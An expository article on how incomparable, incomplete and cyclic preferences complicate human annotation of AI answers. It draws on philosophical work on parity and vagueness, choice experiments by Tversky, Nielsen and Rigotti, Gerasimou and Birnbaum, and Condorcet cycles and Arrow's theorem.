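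Premise 4 is hard to deny if "equally good" means that there is no difference in worth. Luce's coffee drinker, who was indifferent between neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last, seems to contradict it, but only failed to taste a difference that was there. Annotators, however, report the differences they notice. Suppose F, G and F+ are worth 0, 1 and 2, and an annotator notices only differences above 1.5. This annotator prefers F+ to F and ties G with both, which looks like incomparability even though all three answers lie on one scale.

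Running the test in both directions deals with this case. Write u for worth and t for the threshold. If the annotator prefers F+ to F but not to G, then

$$u(F) + t < u(F^+) \le u(G) + t$$

so G must be worth more than F. Now improve the gentle answer to G+. If the annotator prefers G+ to G but not to F, the same reasoning makes F worth more than G. Both cannot be true, so an annotator who hesitates in both directions does not fit a single scale with a fixed threshold. The threshold might still vary from pair to pair, though. A clumsy sentence stands out between two nearly identical texts and is easy to overlook when everything else differs too.

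Premises 1 and 3 are the most open to dispute. They state that neither answer is better, but the annotator reports only being unable to rank the two answers. Someone comparing the populations of two towns from memory may be unable to rank them, even after hearing that ten people have just moved to one of them, yet one town may still be larger. The small-improvement test shows that the annotator had not judged F and G equally good, but it doesn't show whether one of them is in fact better. Philosophers have given at least four answers to that question.

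### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

In 1986 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz accepted that in such cases neither option is better and the two are not equal, and he called the options incomparable. For Raz, the mark of incomparability is that some third option is, or could be, better than one of them but not better than the other, as with F+, F and G. One of his examples is the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

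Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, agrees that neither of two such items is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they are still comparable in a fourth way, which Chang calls being "on a par". The main support is the chaining argument. It starts with a frank answer so rude and muddled that it is plainly worse than G, and therefore comparable with it. A series of tiny improvements then turns this answer into F. If no tiny improvement can make a comparable pair incomparable, F is comparable with G too. Since F is neither better nor worse than G, nor equal to it, F must stand in a fourth relation to G.

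Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the puzzle in which adding one grain of sand never turns a non-heap into a heap, so no amount of sand is ever a heap. Chang foresaw the objection and denied that "comparable" is vague, but Elson rejects this defence. The chain itself gives another reason for doubt, because it starts with an answer worse than G and ends with F, which is not worse than G. Either one tiny improvement made the answer no longer worse than G, or there was no sharp point at which this changed. Chang needs a reason why answers could not stop being comparable with G in the same way. *Parity and Comparability* also challenges this part of Chang's case.

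John Broome argued in 1997 that the hard cases are vague. On his view, there may be no fact about whether F is better than G, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Premises 1 and 3 are then neither true nor false. Broome's argument relies on the collapsing principle: if it is false that G is better than F, and not false that F is better than G, then F is better than G.

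If F starts out incomparable with G and we improve it step by step until it clearly beats G, the claim "F is better than G" goes from false to true. It is hard to believe that rewording one sentence makes the difference, so there should be a range of versions for which the claim is neither true nor false. But throughout that range it is false that G is better, so by the collapsing principle it is true that F is better. The range therefore disappears, leaving an implausibly sharp boundary. Broome concludes that F and G were never incomparable and that the comparison was only vague. The weak point is the collapsing principle, because it turns a claim that is merely not false into a true one.

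Chang also replies that when a man is borderline bald, people can agree to call him bald and nothing is left to settle. An annotator who flips a coin between F and G has still not settled what the owner needs to hear. The reply fits this example, but it may show only that the choice matters. The exact moment at which a dying patient counts as dead can also be vague, and nobody would be content to settle that with a coin flip.

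The remaining possibility is that one answer is better, or they are equal, and the annotator does not know which. Donald Regan defended this view, full comparability, in 1997. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, rejects ignorance as an explanation of the hard cases. Chang's most persuasive example is a person deciding whether a cup of coffee or a cup of tea tastes better to them. It would be odd if the tea tasted better to them and they couldn't tell. This reply applies well to annotation if the developers ask which answer the annotator likes more. It applies less well if they ask which would help the owner more, because the annotator lacks many of the relevant facts.

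Some observations could narrow down the possible explanations. If the annotator learns that the owner's other dog has the same symptoms and now prefers the frank answer, the hesitation came at least partly from missing facts. If the annotator still hesitates after learning every relevant fact, the only ignorance left is about how much honesty and comfort are worth, and no experiment could reveal that directly. If the comparison is vague, the annotator should waver for a while as F improves before putting it above G, but tiredness and inattention would cause wavering too.

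Incomparability and parity are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict the same verdicts on F, F+ and G. In *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, Carlson tries to define parity using only "better than". If that works, comparisons with many other answers might in principle distinguish the two. A developer collecting labels does not need to wait for this, because an option such as "neither is better, and they are not equal" records the hesitation correctly on Raz's and Chang's views, and still distinguishes it from indifference on the other two.

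### Indecision in choices

Economists usually prefer to study what people choose rather than what they say about their judgments. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that choices alone may distinguish indifference from indecision. In their theory, a person faced with several options is willing to take any option that no other available option beats. Applied to the three answers, this gives the following choices:

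| Available answers | Acceptable if F and G are equally good | Acceptable if F and G are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| F, G | F or G | F or G |
| F+, G | F+ | F+ or G |
| F, F+, G | F+ | F+ or G |

When F+ is added to F and G, an indifferent person rejects both F and G, while an indecisive person rejects only F. Eliaz and Ok generalized this distinction. A person who is indifferent between two options accepts both or rejects both whenever both are available. A person is indecisive if they accept one and reject the other from one menu, but accept the rejected option from another menu that also contains both.

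This rule can exclude indifference but cannot confirm it. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, points out that a person who always accepts two options together might be unable to compare them rather than indifferent between them. Relabelling every case of indifference as indecision leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Eliaz and Ok avoid this problem by adding an assumption about which preferences people can have.

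Gerasimou's alternative lets people select several options or put off choosing. In this theory, a person chooses only if some option is at least as good as every other, and otherwise waits. Someone indifferent between F and G selects both, while someone who cannot compare them selects neither while both are available. An annotation form could copy this with one button for "either is fine" and another for "I can't decide".

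### When people may decline to choose

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness, but they conceded that dropping this assumption might be more realistic. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) tested how often completeness fails in a deliberately simple setting. Their 639 main participants, recruited online, compared gambles that paid according to whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for any other word. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of two fixed ones, once with a free choice of response and once with a forced choice. In the free version, they could rank one gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer that they did not know how they ranked them.

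Nielsen and Rigotti had to get honest "don't know" answers without rewarding or punishing them. They told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose a gamble for them from a new pair. The algorithm ignored every "don't know". Participants therefore had a reason to rank the two gambles in a pair when they were sure and to answer "don't know" when they weren't.

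Of these participants, 39% answered "don't know" at least once, but across all participants the answer was used in only about 3% of comparisons. Those who used it did so in 3.3 of their 50 comparisons on average. Participants seemed to distinguish not knowing from indifference. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% ranked the two exactly the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". They also used the two answers for different kinds of pairs. With one of the fixed gambles, the payoffs were 9.2 apart on average when people did not know and 6.0 apart when they were indifferent. Indecision may be most common for pairs that differ a great deal in kind, like the frank and gentle answers.

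Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether participants were unsure how likely a verb was. They gave about 300 new people the exact odds, and 37% still answered "don't know" at least once, so most of the indecision seems to have come from unsettled tastes, such as how much risk to take. When another 200 people faced pairs with hidden payoffs and deliberately confusing sums, 76% answered "don't know" at least once. Missing information and difficult arithmetic can evidently produce the same response as conflicting tastes.

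Transitivity failed in 4.0% of the forced choices, compared with 1.7% when participants could decline to rank a pair and only clear preferences counted. The second figure rises to 3.3% if violations involving indifference are included, so much of the gap comes from how one treats ties. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute a significant part of the forced violations to indecision and indifference, because 29% of them involved a pair that the person had ranked as equal or declined to rank when not forced to choose. But 22% of the transitive comparisons also involved such a pair, so these pairs add some violations, though fewer than the 29% suggests.

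When forced to choose, participants also went against 14% of the clear preferences they had given in the free version. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal indecision that people are unaware of, and by that measure 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is weak evidence of indecision, because each person stated about 45 clear preferences. If people slipped 14% of the time, independently on each pair, more than 99% of them would reverse at least one. Better evidence is that reversals were most common on the pairs that other people declined to rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two fixed gambles. Even this does not show that the gambles were incomparable, since people also slip more often when two options are nearly equal in worth. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot separate hidden indecision from randomness in choice.

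Other researchers let people pay to wait. The economist Thomas Schelling reportedly once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and left with neither. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, recreated this situation in a laboratory with menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could select "I'm not choosing now", knowing that if they later won a headset from that menu, they would choose then and lose £1 in the first experiment or £0.50 in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 in the first experiment and £6 in the second.

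According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% of people used the option to wait. When this group did choose, its choices were generally more consistent than those of the group that had to choose every time. In the first experiment, people could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they may have waited to get more information. In the second they could not, and waiting taught them nothing new. A personality questionnaire also supported the idea that waiting reflected indecision. People who sometimes waited scored higher on indecisiveness than those who never did, and in the forced group the indecisive people made more inconsistent choices. The difference in consistency between the groups shrank over the session, perhaps because people who had to choose gradually worked out what they liked.

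Gerasimou's experiment added the option of selecting several items. It involved 282 people and 50 menus, each with two, three or four pairs of £10 gift cards for shops, cafés and restaurants. Waiting cost £0.30, and changing one's mind at the end cost £1.20. After removing nine people who always waited or always selected everything, Gerasimou compared 135 people who could wait with 138 who could not. Of those who could wait, 51% did so at least once. The choices of 13% of this group perfectly fitted a complete, transitive ranking, compared with only 4% of those who could not wait.

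People who skip a menu have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To check whether this explained the gap, Gerasimou simulated people who chose at random from only those menus where a real participant had chosen. Almost none of them were perfectly consistent, which rules out pure luck. The simulation doesn't rule out that participants had complete rankings but made mistakes on close calls, since skipping those calls would also make them look more consistent. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because Gerasimou ran the free group in September 2019 and the forced group in January 2020 and September 2021.

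In data released later, Gerasimou (2026) found that a complete ranking with ties best explained 33% of participants and a model of incomplete preferences best explained 22%. The other 45% fitted none of the models well. In the original analysis, nearly two-thirds of the people with incomplete preferences were indifferent between some gift cards and indecisive between others. For these people, a single "tie" button would have recorded indifference and indecision as the same response.

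### The appeal of a coin toss

People sometimes ask for a coin toss because they cannot decide, but they may also prefer the toss to either option. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a person can bet on either colour. A bet on red could be hopeless, whereas letting a fair coin pick the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. A cautious person might rank the coin toss above both bets, and this is a complete preference. An experimenter who treats every request for randomization as indecision will misclassify this person.

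In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let people choose between a gamble with known odds and a bet on an event with unknown odds, or leave the choice to a random device. About half of the participants behaved like people who consider a range of probabilities and prefer one option only if it is better across the whole range. If each option is better under some of those probabilities, such a person has no preference. Cettolin and Riedl also measured how much participants would pay to randomize. Someone who likes randomizing for its own sake should pay at least a little for it, so the researchers took unwillingness to pay anything as a sign of incomplete preferences.

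In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) looked for choices that no complete preference could explain, even one that included a liking for randomization. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. For each shape, they reported the known chance of winning that they would accept in place of the bet. They could give a single percentage or a range. If the computer drew a chance inside the range, a fair coin toss would decide whether they got that chance or the bet.

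Someone might give a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. If the computer draws a 54% chance, this person has asked for a coin toss between that chance and a bet on the left shape, and would ask for the same with the right shape. If their preferences are complete, each coin toss must be at least as good to them as a plain 54% chance. If they also like to randomize, a mixture of the two coin tosses must be at least as good as 54% too. But the mixture gives them the 54% chance half the time and a bet on a randomly chosen shape the other half. That bet wins 50% of the time, so their overall chance of winning is 52%. Anyone who wants the prize would prefer a 54% chance to a 52% chance, so this person cannot both have complete preferences and like to randomize.

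Participants gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those rounds, or about a sixth of all rounds, their answers did not fit any complete preference of this broad kind. Their liking for randomization therefore explains many of the ranges but not all. This result depends on other assumptions, including that people treat each question separately and that their preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity.

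Halevy and colleagues also criticise the earlier designs because people may put off a choice to keep their options open or because they expect their tastes to change. Participants who like to randomize could not have taught Nielsen and Rigotti's algorithm to do so, and might have answered "don't know" for that reason. This would not explain why so many participants answered "don't know" about some pairs and "exactly the same" about others, but it makes the 39% figure less certain.

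The shapes experiment also shows that economists and philosophers mean different things by incompleteness. One shape was larger, and everyone preferred to bet on the larger one. Participants could not rank the bets because they did not know a fact, which philosophers would call ignorance rather than incomparability. The same is true of bets on an unknown urn. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles with known odds are closer to the case of the frank and gentle answers, because people there had not settled what they wanted. None of these experiments used text, and choosing between gambles or gift cards may be easier or harder than choosing between two replies to a grieving owner.

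### Labels without an opinion behind them

Some annotators hesitate because they have weighed two answers and found reasons on both sides, and others because they have no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether labels record a preference before deciding how to combine them. They draw on a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same survey question at different times. These people answered without having a settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, and distinguish them from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

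Researchers looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed the greeting as a non-attitude and the Kanye West answer as a constructed preference, because a reader could see its neutrality as either balanced or evasive. They attributed 57% of the cases to non-attitudes, 32% to constructed preferences and 9% to faults such as careless reading. The remaining case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

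These percentages depend on how the researchers read the content. They classed an unstable rating as a non-attitude when the exchange gave no plausible basis for a preference, which helps explain why they put every unstable rating of generic content in that class. The 44 cases also exclude everyone whose ratings stayed within 15 points.

Their second dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of the ratings of these pairs, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

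Inconsistent annotators also tended to be more lenient. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, even though each prompt had several annotators. But some of the link between inconsistency and leniency could be arithmetic, because a person who scores nearly everything at 95 has a high average and little room to be inconsistent. The changed labels are also not known to be better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

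Some theorists would count all this instability as incompleteness. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, define a preference as an attraction that lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in presentation. They describe an experiment on two plans for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When asked to choose, 48% of people picked the full clean-up. Others saw the plans with one cost missing and filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 12% preferred the full clean-up. Under this definition, people whose choice depends on the method have no preference between the plans. The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish people who are torn between the plans from people who have never thought about the issue.

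Suppose one annotator cannot rank the frank and gentle answers, F and G, and another cannot rank two answers that give different doses of a sedative. Their labels need different treatment in training. The first annotator prefers F+ to F, ranks both F and G above a paragraph of stock phrases, and can explain what favors each answer. These judgments are stable, and a developer would want to keep them. The second doesn't know whether a slightly higher dose would improve an answer or make it dangerous, so a developer loses nothing by dropping that label.

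If a form offers only two choices, an annotator who thinks neither answer is better and one who doesn't know enough to judge may both choose differently when they see the same pair again. A filter that removes inconsistent annotators would then discard both, even though the first made a considered judgment. If the form also offers "neither is better" and "I don't know enough", each of them can give the same answer both times.

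## Cycles in one person's choices

An annotator can have a clear preference in every pair and still find no best answer, because the preferences run in a circle. Careless clicking can cause this, but so can a sensible rule. Suppose an annotator judges three answers to a medical question on accuracy and clarity:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 |
| B | 87 | 7 |
| C | 84 | 9 |

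An annotator who cares most about accuracy but finds small differences in it hard to judge might pick the more accurate of two answers when they differ by more than 4 points, and the clearer one otherwise. If answer A is 3 points more accurate than B, and B is 3 points more accurate than C, but C is the clearest and A the least clear, this annotator picks B over A and C over B for clarity. A and C differ by 6 points, so the annotator picks A over C for accuracy, and the three choices form a cycle.

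*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Amos Tversky, 1969) calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. It adds Luce's threshold to a dictionary-style order, in which the second criterion counts only when the first does not decide between the two outputs. The cycle arises because the annotator judges some pairs by the first criterion and others by the second.

The rule also ignores information. When the annotator compares A with C, C's large advantage in clarity counts for nothing. Tversky described a second model, the additive difference model, in which every difference counts:

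$$x \text{ is better than } y \text{ exactly when } \phi_1\big(u_1(x)-u_1(y)\big) + \phi_2\big(u_2(x)-u_2(y)\big) + \dots > 0$$

Here u₁(x) is the value of x on the first quality, and the function φ₁ turns a difference on that quality into an advantage or a disadvantage. If each φ just multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the result is the same as comparing a weighted total for each answer, so no cycle is possible. But suppose that large gaps in accuracy count disproportionately, so that a gap of d points is worth d²/6, while a gap in clarity is worth its own size. A 3-point lead in accuracy is then worth 1.5 and loses to a 2-point lead in clarity, while a 6-point lead in accuracy is worth 6 and beats a 4-point lead in clarity. This produces the same cycle, even though the annotator weighed both qualities every time.

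Tversky proved that with three or more qualities, this model guarantees transitivity only if every φ multiplies the difference by a fixed weight. With two qualities, the functions can also be curved if they have the same shape after a change of units. An annotator who weighs accuracy, clarity and warmth this way, with even one curved function, must therefore have a cycle among some possible answers, though the theorem doesn't show whether anyone would ever write those answers.

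### Tversky's lotteries

Tversky designed five lotteries to bring out such cycles. Lottery a offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the next four paid 25 cents less than the one before and had a chance 1/24 higher, ending with e, which offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The cards gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so the discs of neighbouring lotteries looked much alike. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbours by payoff and between distant lotteries by the chance of winning.

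In a pretest with 18 Harvard students, eight mostly chose the lottery with the higher payoff from neighbouring pairs but chose e over a. Tversky invited only these eight to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, they chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other lotteries mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. They had to pick one lottery every time.

The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. The majority choices of six of the eight participants contained cycles, and Tversky reported that five participants violated transitivity to a statistically significant degree. One participant said they chose by payoff when two lotteries were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart, but did not think this would make their choices intransitive.

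How often the pattern appeared depended on the lotteries. Tversky gave another 36 students the pretest with three sets of lotteries. Thirteen showed the pattern on the original set, compared with six when the chances of winning were further apart and eight when the payoffs were closer together.

### Two conditions for choices that vary

People often choose differently when they see the same pair again, so researchers have to decide what transitivity means for percentages. Write P(a,b) for the chance that a person chooses a over b. Tversky used a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

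$$\text{if } P(a,b) \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P(b,c) \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } P(a,c) \ge \tfrac12$$

This rules out cycles in a person's majority choices. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), prefer the triangle inequality, which must hold however the three options are labelled:

$$P(a,b) + P(b,c) - P(a,c) \le 1$$

The two conditions can give opposite verdicts:

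| P(a,b) | P(b,c) | P(a,c) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Broken, since c usually beats a | Satisfied: the sum is 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Satisfied | Broken: the sum is 1.1 |

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the first row with a professor who always meets a student at the closest of three places. On Mondays the alumni center is closest and the library second. On Wednesdays the library is closest and the coffee shop second, and on Fridays the coffee shop is closest and the alumni center second. The professor's ranking is transitive every day, but over the three days the alumni center ranks above the library twice, the library ranks above the coffee shop twice, and the coffee shop ranks above the alumni center twice. An annotator could produce the same percentages by caring most about accuracy in one session, clarity in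 the next and warmth in a third.

A person who only switches between strict rankings cannot produce the second row. Such a person would rank b above a 10% of the time and c above b 10% of the time. At least 80% of the time, they would therefore rank a above b and b above c, and so choose a over c, but the second row has them doing so only 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, in which the gaps between scores add up, would require almost 99%.

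### Recounting the eight participants

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistics. Tversky had measured how much worse weak stochastic transitivity fitted the data than an unrestricted model did, and compared the difference with a standard chi-square distribution. That distribution is wrong for a condition made of inequalities, because when the data break the condition, the best fit that satisfies it lies on its boundary. With a corrected test, only one of the eight participants violated the condition significantly. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that later, more accurate versions of the test raise the number to three. The correction had little influence at first. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

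Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the triangle inequality on the same data and found one significant violation. Tversky's first participant shows why there weren't more. This person went against the order a, b, c, d, e in 25%, 15%, 20% and 15% of the choices between neighbours, which adds up to 75%. If they were switching between rankings at these rates, they held the full order at least 25% of the time, and so should have chosen a over e in at least 5 of 20 trials on average. They did so in 3, a shortfall that could easily be chance.

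The researchers also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. These students judged an updated version of Tversky's lotteries, a set with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches, coffees and paperback books. Two of the 54 combinations of student and set broke the triangle inequality significantly, both from the same student. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. They also object to forced choices, because people who are indifferent or undecided may pick each option about half the time, which easily produces cycles by chance. Nielsen and Rigotti's results give this objection some support, since their participants made more intransitive choices when they could not decline to rank a pair.

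Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, point out that studies' conclusions depend on how they model the variation in people's choices. They used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two models. Ranyard and colleagues report that this method gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight participants and against the triangle inequality for three.

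Tversky's first participant is one of those three, although the significance test found no clear violation. The results differ because the significance test depends on whether the most favourable mixture of rankings could have produced the choices, whereas the Bayes factor averages over all the mixtures the model allows. Most of those mixtures make this participant's choices very unlikely.

### Errors and changes of mind

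Percentages for single pairs cannot settle whether a person's preferences form cycles, however many choices the person makes. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a about two-thirds of the time, and has the reverse preferences the rest of the time. This person's preferences always form a cycle. But the percentages satisfy the triangle inequality and are the same as those of the professor, whose preferences never form a cycle.

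The inequality can also fail for someone with one fixed, transitive ranking. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of a person who prefers a to b to c, but picks the wrong option in 10% of choices between a and b, 10% between b and c, and 30% between a and c. The probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c, and a over c are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. Errors break the inequality whenever the error rate for a and c exceeds the other two rates combined. This could happen if a and c differ in more respects than the other pairs and are therefore harder to compare.

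Birnbaum's solution, the true-and-error model, requires people to judge each pair at least twice in a short session. It assumes that their true preferences can change between sessions but not within one, so any reversal within a session is an error. If the error rate is e, a person reverses a choice with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. Three options form three pairs, which allow eight patterns of choices, two of them cycles. Researchers estimate how often each pattern is the person's true one, then check whether the model fits the data significantly worse when they set the probabilities of the two cycles to zero.

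There is some evidence that preferences drift. Birnbaum reanalysed the choices of the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment and found that 15 of them made more similar choices in rounds closer together. This is a problem for the test of the triangle inequality, which assumes that each choice is independent of the others.

Most experiments using the true-and-error model have found few cycles. In 2007, Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave 327 people lotteries like Tversky's, with prizes 100 times larger, and estimated that about 1% had truly cyclic preferences. *Risky Decision Making* (Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, 2016) tested another possible source of cycles. Many people choose a complicated lottery over another that is better at every point, because the advantage is hard to see. The researchers thought the same people might rank both lotteries correctly against a simpler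 one in between, which would complete a cycle. Very few participants, if any, had such a cycle in their true preferences.

Birnbaum's 2021 experiment found more. The students chose between lotteries whose prize depended on the colour of a marble, such as these:

| Lottery | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

Lottery X pays more than lottery Y on two colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Anyone who always picks the lottery that pays more on more colours will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Birnbaum analysed the choices of 22 students, who judged each pair from four such sets of lotteries 60 times over 30 short sessions. Most students usually had transitive preferences, but seven had significant cycles at least part of the time, three in the direction just described and four in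 the opposite direction.

One of the seven students made mostly transitive choices at first, then repeated the same cycle on all four sets throughout the last eight sessions. This student's overall percentages still satisfied the triangle inequality. The true-and-error model fitted the student's data poorly, so its exact estimates are doubtful, but the raw choices clearly show the cycle.

### How many people, and by what rule

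Ranyard and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's experiment and four replications, which together involved 116 people. They had choices for 90 of them, because two experiments had dropped people after a pretest. They compared a simple additive difference model with a threshold model that includes the lexicographic semiorder.

Tversky's first participant chose the higher payoff 81% of the time when the lotteries were one step apart, 65% at two steps, 43% at three and 15% at four. Someone who weighs the differences, as in the additive difference model, could well change gradually like this, whereas the threshold model would produce one sudden drop. Among the 34 people whose choices best fitted a model with majority cycles, conventional tests favoured the additive difference model for 23 and the threshold model for 2, and could not separate them for 9.

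The three experiments without a pretest give a better idea of how common these cycles are. Of their 77 participants, 24 best fitted a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity according to conventional tests, and 31 did according to Bayes factors. For models that violate the triangle inequality, the numbers were 11 and 20. The share of people with cycles therefore ranges from 14% to 40%, depending on the criterion and the statistical method, while Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated about 1% for similar lotteries. The studies support the claim that a minority of people choose in cycles when researchers design the options to produce them, but they don't establish a single rate or provide an estimate for other options.

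The pattern is at least not pure chance. In four of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues could predict a person's cycles in one part from their choices in another. They expected 29 people to have majority cycles, and 19 of them did by conventional tests, compared with 4 of 31 others. But someone who switches between transitive rankings in steady proportions would be just as predictable.

Other choices are hard to explain with either of Tversky's rules. Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered people a lottery that paid $4.25 or $3.25 and another that paid $7.25 or $1.25. When both lotteries had a 5% chance of paying the higher prize, 95% of people preferred the first, but only 7% did when that chance was 95%. Under both rules, the chance of the higher prize should not matter, because the lotteries do not differ in it. Birnbaum (2010) reports four more studies in which most people's choices showed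 such interactions between chances and prizes.

Birnbaum therefore suspects that any real cycles in Tversky's experiment had a simpler cause. People may have combined chance and payoff into one value for each lottery, but treated two nearly equal discs as identical. An annotator could produce a cycle in the same way by missing a small factual error in one comparison and noticing a larger one in the next.

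### From lotteries to long answers

In Tversky's second experiment, which is somewhat closer to judging text, 36 students chose which of two college applicants to admit, based on charts of their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky used a pretest to select 15 students and gave them new profiles, spaced to match their apparent thresholds. About 31% of the triples in their choices formed cycles. Weak stochastic transitivity would predict 20%, and a lexicographic semiorder would predict 30%.

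The instructions probably encouraged students to use a threshold. They said that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which are both good reasons to use one. Guidelines for annotators can have the same effect. Annotators who must put accuracy first, and consider clarity only when two answers are about equally accurate, are following a lexicographic semiorder, and each annotator decides what "about equally" means.

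The layout of the task may also affect how often cycles occur. Tversky argued that people tend to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time, and to compare options quality by quality when the qualities are shown one at a time. An annotator who reads two long answers in turn might therefore give each an overall value, and choices based on such values cannot form a cycle. A form with separate comparisons of accuracy, clarity and warmth might make cycles more likely. The lottery experiments did not test this prediction.

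Long answers differ in many qualities, which gives cycles more ways to arise. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on warmth. An annotator who picks the answer that is better on more qualities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as a majority of three voters with those rankings would. But this takes an unusual balance of strengths. If A is more accurate, clearer and warmer than the other two, it wins under every rule described here. In Tversky's lotteries, a higher payoff always came with a lower chance of winning, and even there, a change in spacing cut the number of people who showed the cyclic pattern by about half.

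To find out how often one person's judgments of text form cycles, researchers would need the same annotator to compare all three pairs at least twice in a session, and preferably over several sessions. Tversky could hide repeated pairs of lotteries among similar ones, but an annotator is likely to recognise a long answer and may repeat the earlier choice from memory. The true-and-error model would then underestimate the error rate, and a researcher could mistake a repeated error for a true preference.

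## Combining the judgments of many people

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member has a transitive ranking. Suppose three annotators judge answers A, B and C to a medical question. The first cares only about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. The second cares only about clarity and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares only about warmth and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

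| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Each preference in the cycle has a two-thirds majority, and no set of scores can match all three.

The three groups of annotators can differ in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that these rankings produce a cycle whenever each is held by less than half of the annotators. With shares of 45%, 40% and 15%, for example, A beats B with 60% of the votes, B beats C with 85%, and C beats A with 55%. Asking more people from the same population would measure this cycle more precisely but would not remove it.

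### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Perhaps a better way of combining rankings would avoid the circle. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed how much any such method has to give up. Arrow considered rules that take a ranking from each person, accept every possible combination of rankings, and always return a total order for the group. With at least two people and three options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

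- **Unanimity**, also called the Pareto condition: if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where they put C.
- **No dictator:** there is no person whose preferences the group always adopts.

Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions, but it can produce a cycle instead of a total order. A rule that ranks every pair and never produces a cycle must break one of the conditions. Few people would accept a dictator or a rule that can overturn a unanimous verdict, so in practice they give up independence. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) describes the same choice between transitivity and pairwise independence.

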